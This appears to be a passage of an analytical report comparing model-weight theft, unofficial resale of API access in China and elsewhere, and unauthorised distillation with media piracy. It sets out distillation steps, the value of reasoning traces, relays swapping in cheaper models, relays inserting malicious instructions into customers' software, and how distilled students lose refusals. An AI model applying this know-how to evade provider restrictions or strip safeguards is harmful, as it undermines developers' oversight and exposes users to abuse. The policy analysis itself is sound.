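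These assessments help identify who might try to steal model weights, but they measure ability better than desire. An amateur may badly want a leading model's weights but have no chance of getting them, and a gang capable of stealing them may see no profit in it.

A free API would satisfy most hobbyists who want help with writing or code, but not those who want to modify a model, run it offline or have it write things the provider forbids. An open model some months behind the best would suit nearly all of them, because a hobbyist loses little by waiting.

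Many criminals seem to want a good model at someone else's expense. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes Google's findings on gangs that hijack companies' access to models, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Free APIs would remove much of the profit from this, but they would not help criminals whose requests the provider refuses or who fear leaving a record.

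An open model would help with both price and control. A model that is a few months old is still good enough for writing fraudulent emails. Its age may matter a great deal for finding flaws in software, since defenders with a newer model may already have fixed the flaws it could find. So a few criminals would still have a reason to want the best weights, but most would not.

A free API would not satisfy a rival company that wants to sell its own leading model, although it could help the company copy one. US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company could also start from an open model, but its competitors can use the same one.

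The leader's weights would give a rival a finished product and some knowledge of how the leader made it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, treats this knowledge as valuable in its own right. It notes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date would need nearly three times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result.

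A company that openly sold a stolen model would risk exposure and a lawsuit, so a rival may want the methods used to build the model more than the model itself. The weights reveal only some of those methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the rest are in code, documents and people's heads, so a rival that mainly wants the methods may not try to steal the weights at all.

A state's intelligence service would not want a foreign company to see its questions, so even a free API would be of limited use to it. An open model would keep those questions private but may leave the state behind its adversaries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary who stole weights could erase years of technological advantage. A state might also want an adversary's model to find out what it can do.

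In 2023, after RAND had published an interim version of its report, co-author Sella Nevo told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. US security agencies now warn about the copying of commercial models, which suggests he was broadly right. If so, the states with the most resources for stealing weights also have the strongest reasons to want them, and neither an API nor an older open model gives them what they want. The analogy with piracy works best for hobbyists, but they are the least able to steal weights.

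### Three leaks

The 2022 leak from NovelAI, a paid service that generates images, looks most like ordinary piracy. On 30 November its developer, Anlatan, asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a user's files and 23 copies of them. In the notice, archived by GitHub (2022), Anlatan accused the user of helping "software piracy" by linking to the leaked software, and said it had caught the same user distributing its model before. Every copy had "lowvram" in its name, a label for versions that run on graphics cards with little memory, so the people sharing them evidently had home users in mind.

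These users could already download the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model on which NovelAI had built its anime models, for free. But a general image model was a poor fit for someone who wanted good anime pictures, much as a large film catalogue is a poor fit for someone who wants one particular series. In August 2024 NovelAI published the weights of its oldest anime model. By then it had newer models on its website, so it could allow research and personal use of the old one without losing much business.

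LLaMA is better evidence of demand for control. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the model free to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later, a link appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan, and the weights spread from there. Price can't explain the interest, because Meta wasn't charging anything and ChatGPT was also free to use. The public had no other way to get a language model this good that they could keep and alter.

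Legal and leaked copies of LLaMA gave people the same control over the model. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how one person ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip and another ran a smaller version on a laptop. A third, who noted that he had downloaded his copy legitimately, built a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech.

Meta filed takedown requests but kept sharing its models, telling CyberScoop that its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". In July 2023 it released a better model, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses, which left little reason to look for the leaked one. Something similar happened in music, where takedowns failed to stop copying and a good legal offer then made much of it pointless. But the leak may not have caused Meta's wider release. According to the senators' letter, Meta's chief AI scientist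 had already called open models key to the company's commercial success.

In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on 4chan. The French company Mistral had recently published a strong open-weight model, Mixtral, but according to Willison it offered its best model, Mistral Medium, only through an API with a waiting list. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed miqu was one of the company's older models and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The Decoder reports that in users' first tests miqu mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, and sometimes beat Mistral Medium.

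People were eager to try miqu, a leaked Mistral model, even though a free one was almost as good. This suggests that even a small gap in capability can sustain some demand for a leaked model, though curiosity about miqu's origin also drew attention to it. Mistral published a larger Mixtral model in April 2024.

RAND counts at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing LLaMA and miqu. The *International AI Safety Report* says there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of weights as of December 2025. Both can be true if passing on weights that a developer has shared with outsiders counts as a leak rather than theft.

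### The record in 2026

News reports often use "model theft" for distillation, which makes the theft of weights look more common than it is. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers two incidents that didn't involve the weights. It reports that companies used large numbers of accounts to extract abilities from Anthropic's Claude, and that Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code.

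The nearest thing to a theft of weights was a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Fireworks said a break-in discovered in early October had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Seyfferth (2026) writes in the summary of *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* that the breach affected model weights.

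The "incomplete models" were presumably ones that customers were still adapting for their own use, and nobody has reported that they included a leading laboratory's weights. According to Greig, investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money, and the group also took billing information and login credentials. In a second breach that month, intruders ran their own program on Fireworks' development machines. The attackers may have valued the accounts and computing power more than the models.

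This short list is weak evidence that few people want stolen weights. A state that had stolen some would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not know about it. Good security can also keep the number of thefts low even when demand is high.

No study has measured the demand for stolen weights or how legal access affects it. Piracy researchers can count downloads, searches and visits before and after a film joins a service, but AI laboratories don't publish comparable figures on attempts to steal their weights. A researcher could count downloads of a leaked model before and after its developer released a better open one, as happened when Llama 2 followed the leaked LLaMA. That would provide some evidence about demand among hobbyists, but none about demand from a state that wants one copy and doesn't search for it publicly.

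### If open models already give people control

A defender of the analogy can reply that stolen weights should be compared with open-weight models, not APIs. Open-weight models offer most of the same control, so the main reason left to steal weights is to get a more capable model. That advantage is small if the best open models are only a few months behind.

Most of those who want control over an AI model can get it legally, so they have little reason to use stolen weights. The legal market for control is large, and Bordeaux (2026) describes Fireworks as serving companies that want more control over their models but find them hard to run at scale. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, including the software company Notion, which used it to offer open-weight models inside its product.

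The gap resembles the delay between a film's cinema release and its arrival on a streaming service. Many people will wait, and those who won't are the most likely to look for a leak. But a film is just as good six months later, while six-month-old capabilities may not be worth much to a state or company in a race. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports researchers' view that open-weight models are closing the gap between China and the United States. A smaller gap should reduce the reward for theft, but won't eliminate it for someone who thinks that coming second is dangerous.

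Developers could remove the gap by publishing their best models, but this would defeat the purpose of preventing theft. RAND points out that securing copies of a model that is already public has no value. Publication would give away the product developers want to sell, and would give the model to anyone who would use it to help make a biological weapon. So this remedy is available only for models that would do little harm if stolen, or whose benefits when open outweigh the harm, and theft of those models was a smaller problem to begin with.

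### Whether hardware keeps casual users out

Anyone with a phone can play a pirated song, but RAND says frontier models take up terabytes of storage. The laptop that ran the smaller LLaMA had 64 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would fill the memory of about 16 such laptops. Most hobbyists therefore couldn't run a stolen frontier model, at least at first.

The hardware barrier is lower than it looks, because people can shrink models. The leaked miqu file was already quantised, which means it stored each weight less precisely to save space, and NovelAI's model had versions for modest graphics cards soon after it leaked. Users can also rent hardware. Alternatively, one group with enough hardware could run a stolen model and sell access to it, as pirate television services do with channels, so customers wouldn't need their own.

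More importantly, the cost of the hardware excludes the people whose demand was easiest to satisfy legally, but it would not deter a state or a large company.

### Many small losses or one large one

A 20% fall in piracy is a success for a film studio. If the studio loses 30,000 sales to piracy, it recovers about 6,000 of them, no matter which pirates stop. With AI model weights, the first theft may do most of the harm, and the benefit of fewer attempts depends heavily on who stops trying.

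Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 amateurs and two states want a model's weights. Each amateur has a 0.01% chance of stealing them in a year, and each state has a 20% chance. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 36.6%. Now suppose that a good open-weight model satisfies every amateur. The number of would-be thieves falls by 98%, far more than any streaming service has reduced piracy, but the probability of a theft falls only to 36.0%.

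If one of the states gave up instead because of the open model, the probability would fall to about 21%, although 99 of the 100 seekers would still be trying. Ranking these two outcomes by average demand would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Piracy has its own version of this problem, since one leak or crack can supply everyone. The studies of Netflix, Hulu and iTunes measured how many people used or looked for pirated copies once these existed, but not whether legal access made anyone less likely to produce the first copy. Their estimates therefore don't help someone who wants to prevent a theft of weights. They are more relevant after a public leak, when many people might ignore the leaked model if a good legal one is available.

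A single theft of model weights does not always do all the harm at once. LLaMA was among the best models of its time, but within five months Meta was giving away a better one, so the leak probably changed little in the long run. A secret theft by one state also differs from a leak that makes the weights available to everyone. The argument for treating one theft as the whole harm is strongest for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, or whose theft would end an important lead, because the developer cannot recall the copy and later improvements in legal access would not undo the damage.

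## Unofficial resale of access to AI models

People who buy resold access to Claude or ChatGPT want the model's answers, not its weights, so this market is the closest AI counterpart to ordinary piracy. One difference is that somebody has to pay for the computing power each resold request uses.

### Where the leading providers don't sell

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't allow access to its API from places including China, Russia and Iran. In June 2024, OpenAI warned that it would block access from China, and it says it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API in unsupported countries.

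Anthropic doesn't sell in China either. On 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). A firm in Singapore, where Claude is sold, therefore can't buy it if a Beijing company owns most of the firm. In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*.

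Resellers serve the customers these rules exclude. A relay, which Zhang and colleagues call a "shadow API", takes payment from customers and forwards their requests to the American provider. Such services advertise openly on Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, according to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026). An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

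Nobody has a reliable figure for the market's size. The headline of Markovic (2026) is *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but the article's summary gives "over 10,800".

Qian lists professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies as customers, based partly on informal conversations. Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence in the published code of research papers. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used language-model APIs, 21 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the addresses of these APIs in other projects and identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them, mostly by authors in places such as China where access is restricted.

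In another market, criminals hijack other people's AI accounts, exploit free trial credits and resell the access, according to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a report by the identity-security company Okta. Their customers may live in countries where they could buy the same service legally. The victim of a hijacking can face a large bill, as in the cases Google described.

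### What resellers charge

Qian reports that Chinese relays typically charge one yuan for access that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and that the usual discount is 70 to 90%. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese user found dozens of relays on Taobao charging a tenth to a fifth of official prices.

Some charge even less. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found median discounts of 94 to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is about $60, or less than two cents on the dollar. (Lenhard gives the rate as $0.13, but that figure appears to be in yuan.)

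Resellers can charge so little because they often get access for less than its official price, for example from promotional credits or other people's unused subscriptions. Some also use accounts bought with stolen cards, though Qian says the share is hard to verify. She also reports an unverified suspicion among Chinese developers that relays sell customers' prompts and the model's answers, which would let a relay profit even if it lost money on access.

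The services popular with researchers charged prices much closer to the official ones. In December 2025 Zhang and colleagues compared the prices of three of them, labelled A, E and H. The table includes DeepSeek's main model for comparison, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose customers in China don't need a relay.

| Price compared with the official API | Service A | Service E | Service H |
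|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | The same | 29% lower | 9% higher |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 38% lower | About five times as high | 20% lower |

If the lack of a legal source lets resellers charge more, their prices relative to the official price should be higher for GPT-5 than for DeepSeek-Chat. This is true of resellers A and H but not of E. Three resellers are too few to settle the question, and it isn't clear that all three were actually selling GPT-5.

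### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of the three services, or 24 combinations. Their main method was to send a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those of known models. It was right 96% of the time in trials on services they had set up themselves.

The answers matched a different model in 11 of the 24 cases, or 46%. In another three, the model matched but the answers were unusually far from those of the official version. Sellers A and E's "GPT-5" looked like a small open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Only H, which charged more than OpenAI, seemed to deliver the real GPT-5, but its GPT-4o-mini looked like a different open-weight model.

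The 46% figure probably overstates deliberate cheating. In four of the 11 cases, the answers matched a newer or larger model from the same family. A seller would usually have little reason to substitute such a model, so the test may have confused closely related models. The other seven matched weaker or older models, which a seller would have an obvious reason to use.

Buyers can also get worse answers even when the seller provides the model it advertised. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three services, although it passed the identity test at all of them. The researchers suspect that the sellers had reduced or switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money.

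Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 relays. They sent all requests from the United States, where both models are sold openly, and compared each relay's answers to factual and reasoning questions with the official API's.

| Relay's advertised price | Relays tested | Relays whose answers differed from the official model's |
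|---|---|---|
| Below official | 10 | 7 |
| Same or higher | 10 | 2 |

A gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the link between low prices and altered service is tentative. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy, but they had only three sellers to compare. A relay that passes Wu and colleagues' test may still be swapping models for some answers. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of a cheaper OpenAI model, the test detected the swap only 4% of the time. A relay can also fail the test without swapping the model, because of altered instructions or settings.

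The advertised discount may also be misleading. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did, and Wu and colleagues confirmed from account balances that one of them charged for the extra tokens. If a relay halves the official price per token but charges for 10,000 extra tokens on a 10,000-token request, the customer pays the full official price for input. With 60,000 extra tokens, the customer pays three and a half times that much.

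A relay can also read everything that passes through it. A study of 428 relays, cited in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), found that nine inserted malicious instructions for the customer's software and 18 misused customers' login credentials.

### What prices reveal about motives

Prices can help distinguish three reasons for buying from a reseller: the provider doesn't sell to the buyer, the official price is too high, or the buyer wants to hide from the provider.

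| Pattern | Motive it points to | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Resale at or above the official price where the provider doesn't sell | Missing availability | Some sellers, such as H, but most reported prices are far lower |
| Discounts where the provider does sell | Price | Wu and colleagues' ten cheap relays, and sales on criminal forums |
| A higher price for anonymous access than for similar access without it | Control | No measurements |

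Anyone who pays a reseller more than the official price must value the model at least that much, so Service H's customers would presumably have bought GPT-5 from OpenAI if they could.

A discount in a country where the provider doesn't sell is much harder to interpret. Competition pushes a relay's price down towards its costs, so the price is a poor guide to the most its customers would pay. If a relay charges $15 for access that costs $100 officially, its customers may include some who would pay no more than $20 and others who would pay $150. The steep discounts in China therefore show that access is cheap to supply, but buyers there might still be willing to pay the official price.

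Many people who buy discounted access would probably settle for a cheaper local model if they had to pay full price, though. In December 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens. GPT-5 officially cost $1.25 and $10, which made its output 24 times as expensive as DeepSeek's. A 90% discount would have cut GPT-5's prices to about $0.13 and $1, roughly comparable to DeepSeek's, so a Chinese developer could have chosen the American model for its quality without paying much more.

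Discounted resale is better evidence that price matters when it happens in countries where the models are officially sold, because buyers there already have a legal source. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports Okta's finding that these sellers charge a fraction of the official price. But neither this report nor Wu and colleagues' study shows where the customers live, and some may be in restricted countries. The even split between cheap and more expensive relays in Wu and colleagues' sample also doesn't show how common each is in the market, because the researchers aimed for about ten of each.

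Some people in countries where the models are officially available also use relays that charge the official price or more. Convenience is a likely reason, since one account can give access to models from several companies.

Demand for control is the hardest to measure because the same purchase can be cheap and anonymous. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The NCSC said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

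The NCSC emphasised low cost, which fits a price motive. But attackers also have reason to hide their identities, which resold access lets them do, and the agency didn't try to separate the two motives. The provider can still refuse their requests or close the account, which may explain why attackers also use open models.

### Would wider legal sale shrink the market?

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users and creates a profitable business for anyone who can supply them. She says that each new check American companies have added has led to new ways round it. Evidence on piracy gives her argument some support, because losing a legal service can send people to unauthorised ones, as happened when Indonesia's main internet provider blocked Netflix.

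Zhang and colleagues also think better legal access would help, and they recommend academic pricing, sponsored access for researchers, and collaborations in which co-authors in supported countries run the experiments. Researchers seem the easiest customers to persuade to switch to legal access, because a paper about GPT-5 is worthless if the answers came from another model.

But some users would probably stay with relays even if they could buy access at the official price. Suppose a hobbyist can pay $100 a month officially or $15 through a relay, and values the risk of a fake model or leaked data at $20. The relay's price plus the risk comes to $35, so the hobbyist would keep using it. A company that values the same risk at $200 would switch. Discounted relays also exist in the United States, where anyone can buy directly, which suggests that wider sale would leave part of the market intact.

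Providers could lower prices in poorer countries, as games publishers do on Steam. But an AI provider also has to pay for computing, so it would lose money if it matched a 95% discount for long. Buyers could also easily resell cheap regional access elsewhere. Closing off sources of cheap supply, such as abused trial credits and stolen accounts, might shrink the discounted part of the market more than offering the service in more countries would.

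The larger objection is that Anthropic refuses these sales on purpose, whereas a studio that fails to release a film in some country usually wants people there to buy it eventually. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that products built on its models could end up serving the military. It also fears that customers would use its models to train competing ones. If those fears are justified, selling to everyone would shrink the black market but defeat the restrictions' purpose.

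On this view, the restrictions can be useful even if some people get around them. A relay may deliver a weaker model, and it may disappear, as four of the 17 services in Zhang and colleagues' study had by April 2026, so a large company would be unwise to build an important product on one. But Qian says the relays' customers include businesses, and with relay access at a tenth of the official price, the ban seems to be a weak obstacle for individual programmers.

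The restrictions also weaken security. When a request comes through a relay, the provider sees the relay's account and not the person behind it, so dangerous users are harder to detect and block. Thousands of ordinary programmers use the same relays, which makes those users even harder to pick out. Selling to the programmers directly, with identity checks, would reduce this problem, but it would not stop a state agency or a criminal from using whatever relays remained. Exclusion has also encouraged the growth of Chinese competitors such as Alibaba's models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

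Feldman and his co-authors prefer enforcement and argue that the US government already has the tools to go after resellers. Many relays operate in China, where offering an unregistered AI service is illegal. According to Qian, however, the authorities there have shown little interest in stopping people from using American models. She also expects a new relay to replace a closed one within hours. The studies of pirate sites suggest that closing a few relays would mostly move customers to others, while closing many at once might persuade some to use a legal alternative. Under the present rules, a Chinese programmer's legal alternative would be a Chinese or open-weight model, so even successful enforcement would bring American providers few new customers in China.

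## Copying AI models by distillation through an API

Anthropic fears that customers will use Claude to train competing models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on the other's abilities. A distiller needs only the model's answers, which an API sells, and not its weights.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial. The accusations of 2025 and 2026 are that companies distilled a competitor's model without permission.

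### From prompts to a trained copy

In its simplest form, distillation has four steps:

1. Collect prompts, such as coding problems or long tasks that require a model to use tools.
2. Send them to the stronger model (the teacher) and record its answers.
3. Throw out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Train another model (the student) to give the same answers to the same prompts.

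The teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts, so that the student learns by trial and error which ones score well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to grade attempts in this way.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer, not only from the answer it ranked first. Applied to a language model choosing its next word, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

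loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's. (The 2015 version also flattened both sets of probabilities, so that unlikely answers counted for more, and added a term for the correct answer where it was known.)

Suppose the teacher gives "doctor" 70%, "nurse" 20% and "surgeon" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is 0.89, and it falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

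An API that returns only text doesn't reveal these percentages. The distiller sees one word, say "doctor", and can only train the student to make that word more likely. The answer doesn't show that the teacher gave "nurse" twice the probability of "surgeon". Asking the same question hundreds of times would reveal the proportions, because the text-only loss averages out to the original loss over many answers, but the distiller pays for every repeat.

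Distillers therefore want each answer to contain as much information as possible. The most valuable part is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before it answers. The final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the trace shows how to solve the problem. Many of the recent accusations concern attempts to obtain traces that the provider had hidden or summarised.

### What the answers cost

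An exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost about 2.1 cents at GPT-5's December 2025 prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| Exchanges | Cost at the official price | Cost through a relay charging a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $21,000 | $2,100 |
| 16 million | $340,000 | $34,000 |
| 151 million | $3.2 million | $320,000 |

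The second and third rows show the sizes of campaigns that Anthropic says it detected. Long programming tasks could easily use ten times as many tokens, which would bring the largest campaign to $32 million at the official price. That is still less than half of the $78 million that RAND gives as the cost of training GPT-4.

The comparison makes distillation look somewhat cheaper than it is. The distiller also needs a capable student model and the chips and expertise to train it, so buying answers avoids only part of the cost of developing a model.

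### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. The News reports that OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions. Mahmood (2026) testified to the committee that April that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models.

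Anthropic published more detailed figures on 23 February. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the total.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. According to PC Gamer, the White House planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. TechRadar (2026) reports that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

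In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The letter gave a count of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). By September Anthropic had much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column shows a rough daily average.

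| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Of the other two companies, Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax secretly set up its own resale service to collect them. The Alibaba figure is more than five times the one in the June letter, although the periods overlap. Either the campaign grew very quickly after the letter or Anthropic later traced much more traffic to Alibaba.

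On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that, according to the agencies, the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of that activity to people associated with Moonshot.

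### How good the evidence is

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, but it has not made the underlying records public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in portraying Chinese competitors as copyists. Still, several American companies have described similar activity and three government agencies have endorsed the accusation, so large-scale distillation probably took place.

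The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much anyone copied. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed them the answers as if they had come from its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but any it didn't save would be closer to unauthorised resale. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems on which it develops its own models, which doesn't require distillation.

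The agencies claimed more than the counts can support. According to CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

ByteDance, a large Chinese developer, apparently built good models without distilling rival ones. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder forbade researchers to distil rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. If that is right, distillation saves time but isn't necessary for building good models.

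### Replies from China, and the charge of hypocrisy

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba had not answered a Chinese newspaper's questions about Anthropic's letter by the time its article appeared. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander". *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound" after the September advisory, and that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

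Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, offered a fuller defence three months before Anthropic named that company. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". His first point is true, but it doesn't answer the accusation, which is about using fraudulent accounts to distil a competitor's model.

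A stronger objection is that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Lichtenberg (2026) mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, whose books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. That history makes it awkward for the company to complain when others train on its models' output.

The two cases differ because distillers agreed to terms that forbid distillation, and Anthropic says many of the accounts behind these campaigns relied on stolen cards and login details. A copied model might also help someone attack a computer network, which an author's book can't do. But the objection does weaken the claim that distillation is wrong simply because it takes value from work someone else paid for, since novelists have as good a complaint on that ground as Anthropic does.

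### How much ability passes to the student

Early results were discouraging for distillers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first rated the copies nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the copies had mostly learned its style. They improved little on tasks the training answers didn't cover and were much less reliable on facts than ChatGPT.

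Distillation works far better with reasoning traces. In a 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek reported training an open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same open model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

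许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports Anthropic's measurements of how much the full trace matters. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's complete reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed about 44% more often but still solved most of the problems, so hiding the exact reasoning is far from a complete defence. These two scores aren't enough to work out how much of the ability came from Claude, because that depends on how well the student did before training.

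OpenAI found a similar pattern in programming and defensive security work. Student models given exact reasoning did better than those given only summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

A student model can't learn a fact that never appears in the answers, so it picks up the teacher model's knowledge unevenly. General problem-solving ability seems to transfer more broadly. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a student towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers barely mention those subjects. If so, a provider can't prevent the transfer just by refusing questions about weapons. The finding would be more convincing if someone who doesn't sell the teacher model published measurements supporting it.

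### Whether safety training survives

Anthropic states without qualification that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a student model. This is clearly true of some safeguards, such as the separate software a provider runs to screen requests and answers, because training the student on the answers cannot reproduce that software.

A student may or may not inherit the refusals that developers train into the model itself. It will learn to refuse if its training examples contain refusals, but a distiller collecting programming answers will rarely come across one and has good reason to discard it as useless. The student's behaviour therefore depends largely on which examples the distiller keeps. According to Anthropic's February post, DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid topics that China censors.

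A distiller can also add safeguards. Anthropic claims, more carefully, that companies have in practice released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities. If the student model's weights are public, users can remove any refusals.

### When the legal product is the means of copying

Legal access to films competes with pirated copies, but legal access to an AI model through an API supplies the answers used to train a copy of it. If a provider halves its prices, ordinary customers have less reason to use a cheap reseller, but a distiller can collect twice as many answers for the same money.

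Improving the product also helps copiers, because a better model's outputs are better training data. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Following Newell's advice to offer a better service than the pirates would have made this problem worse.

Stream-ripping is the form of piracy closest to distillation, since it also uses a legal service to make the copy. But a ripper can copy a whole song by playing it once, while a distiller needs a very large number of answers from a model to make an imitation of it. Requesting that many answers gives AI providers a chance to notice the copying and interrupt it.

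Selling openly to Chinese companies would presumably reduce fake accounts but not the copying. A legal offer could compete with covert distillation only if it provided an equally good model that anyone was free to train on, such as a leading open-weight model with a permissive licence. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and their makers include several of the accused companies.

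### Contracts, copyright and export rules

Terms of service are the simplest remedy and give the provider grounds to close an account. They do little against a company in China that used false names, and they may not bind someone who bought transcripts from a reseller. Martindale describes buying transcripts as the hardest route to block.

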